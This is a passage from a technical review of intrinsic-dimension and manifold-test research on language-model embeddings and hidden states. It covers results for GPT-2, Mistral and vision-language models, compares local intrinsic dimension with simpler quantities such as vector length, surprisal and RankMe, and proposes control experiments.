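About one token in a thousand fails the manifold test, where failure means a p-value below 0.001. If that threshold applied to each token separately, chance alone would produce about 50 failures in GPT-2 and 32 in Mistral. The smallest p-values, between about 5 and 300 in a billion, are already corrected for the number of tests, so at least a few failures are probably real. According to the paper, some of the irregular tokens, such as "affect" and "monitor", have several meanings or grammatical roles. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary but different irregular tokens, which could be due to their training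 or, for many of those tokens, to chance.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a manifold exists, and failing it doesn't rule out a more sharply curved one. The researchers chose the largest usable radius by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. They also argue that irregularities can carry through to the model's output and make its answers less stable, but leave testing this to future work.

In GPT-2, much of the apparent change in dimension between the small and large radii comes from the hub of short vectors, which is a small part of the vocabulary. In Quemy's rerun, the median estimates without those vectors were close, at 41 for the small radius and 57 for the large one.

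These results show why a single dimension estimate per token can mislead. They also conflict with the countability argument if both papers define a manifold the same way. Under the strict definition, a finite set of separate points is a manifold of dimension zero, so no embedding table could fail the test. The test is therefore meaningful only as a description of the embeddings at the radii it covers.

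### Comparison with simpler quantities

The reported correlations, such as higher estimates for texts with higher surprisal, do not depend on whether the estimates deserve to be called dimensions. The name does affect how the correlations are explained and which alternatives the estimates are compared with. The MLE is calculated from neighbour distances, which depend on the lengths of the vectors and on how the variance spreads over directions. If one of these simpler quantities predicts surprise or error equally well, the estimate adds nothing.

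In GPT-2's embedding table, a token's LID partly reflects the length of its vector. Using the MLE with k = 20, Quemy found estimates above 300 for 54% of the longest quarter of vectors but only 4% of the shortest quarter. The long vectors are farther from the hub, so their distances to the short vectors in it are closer to equal. A correlation between LID and some property of these tokens could therefore be a correlation with vector length.

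Shamsi (2026), in *Density Ridge Selective Prediction for LLM and VLM Hallucination Detection*, compares LID with other scores for detecting wrong answers. These are the AUROCs for two models that answer questions about images:

| Model and question set | LID with MLE | Alternative score | AUROC of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3-8B, ScienceQA | 0.511 | Proximity to nearest neighbours | 0.907 |
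| Idefics3-8B, A-OKVQA | 0.725 | Log-probability of the answer | 0.795 |
| SmolVLM, A-OKVQA | 0.470 | Log-probability of the answer | 0.791 |

The log-probability of an answer is the negative of its total surprisal, so surprisal did better than the dimension in the last two rows. With only 60 questions per test, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of at least 0.075. That is too large to separate 0.725 from 0.795, but it can't explain the gap between 0.511 and 0.907. Shamsi gives few details of either geometric score, and the neighbour score may have used labelled correct answers. The hidden states also came from the final layer, which is rarely the best one for detecting errors. The result justifies running the comparison on text models, but it doesn't settle how well LID works.

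Wang and colleagues compared intrinsic dimension with RankMe, a relative of spectral entropy, for choosing a layer. RankMe is the exponential of the entropy computed from singular values instead of eigenvalues. Singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues, so weak directions have more influence. For eigenvalue shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, RankMe gives 2.2 directions, compared with 1.2 for the eigenvalue version. Wang and colleagues found that choosing the first peak in intrinsic dimension gave better layers than choosing the highest RankMe. But choosing the highest intrinsic dimension wasn't reliable either, so the advantage may come from using the first peak rather than from measuring intrinsic dimension. Applying the first-peak rule to RankMe would test this.

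Nobody seems to have tested the correlation with surprisal this way. Viswanathan and colleagues compared prompt-level ID with the entropy of intermediate predictions, which is a different kind of alternative. A researcher could run the test on their 2,244 texts by computing the average vector length, the average distance to the fourth neighbour and the spectral entropy for each text and layer, then fitting a model that predicts average surprisal from these three on half of the texts. If adding the log ID improved predictions on the other half, the estimate would contain information about surprisal that the simpler quantities lack.

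Two changes to the point cloud would narrow down what the estimators measure. Scaling every vector to the same length removes any effect of vector length. Replacing a text's hidden states with random points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance keeps the spectral entropy but destroys clusters and curvature. If the estimated dimension of these random points followed surprisal as closely as that of the hidden states, linear spread would be enough to explain the correlation.
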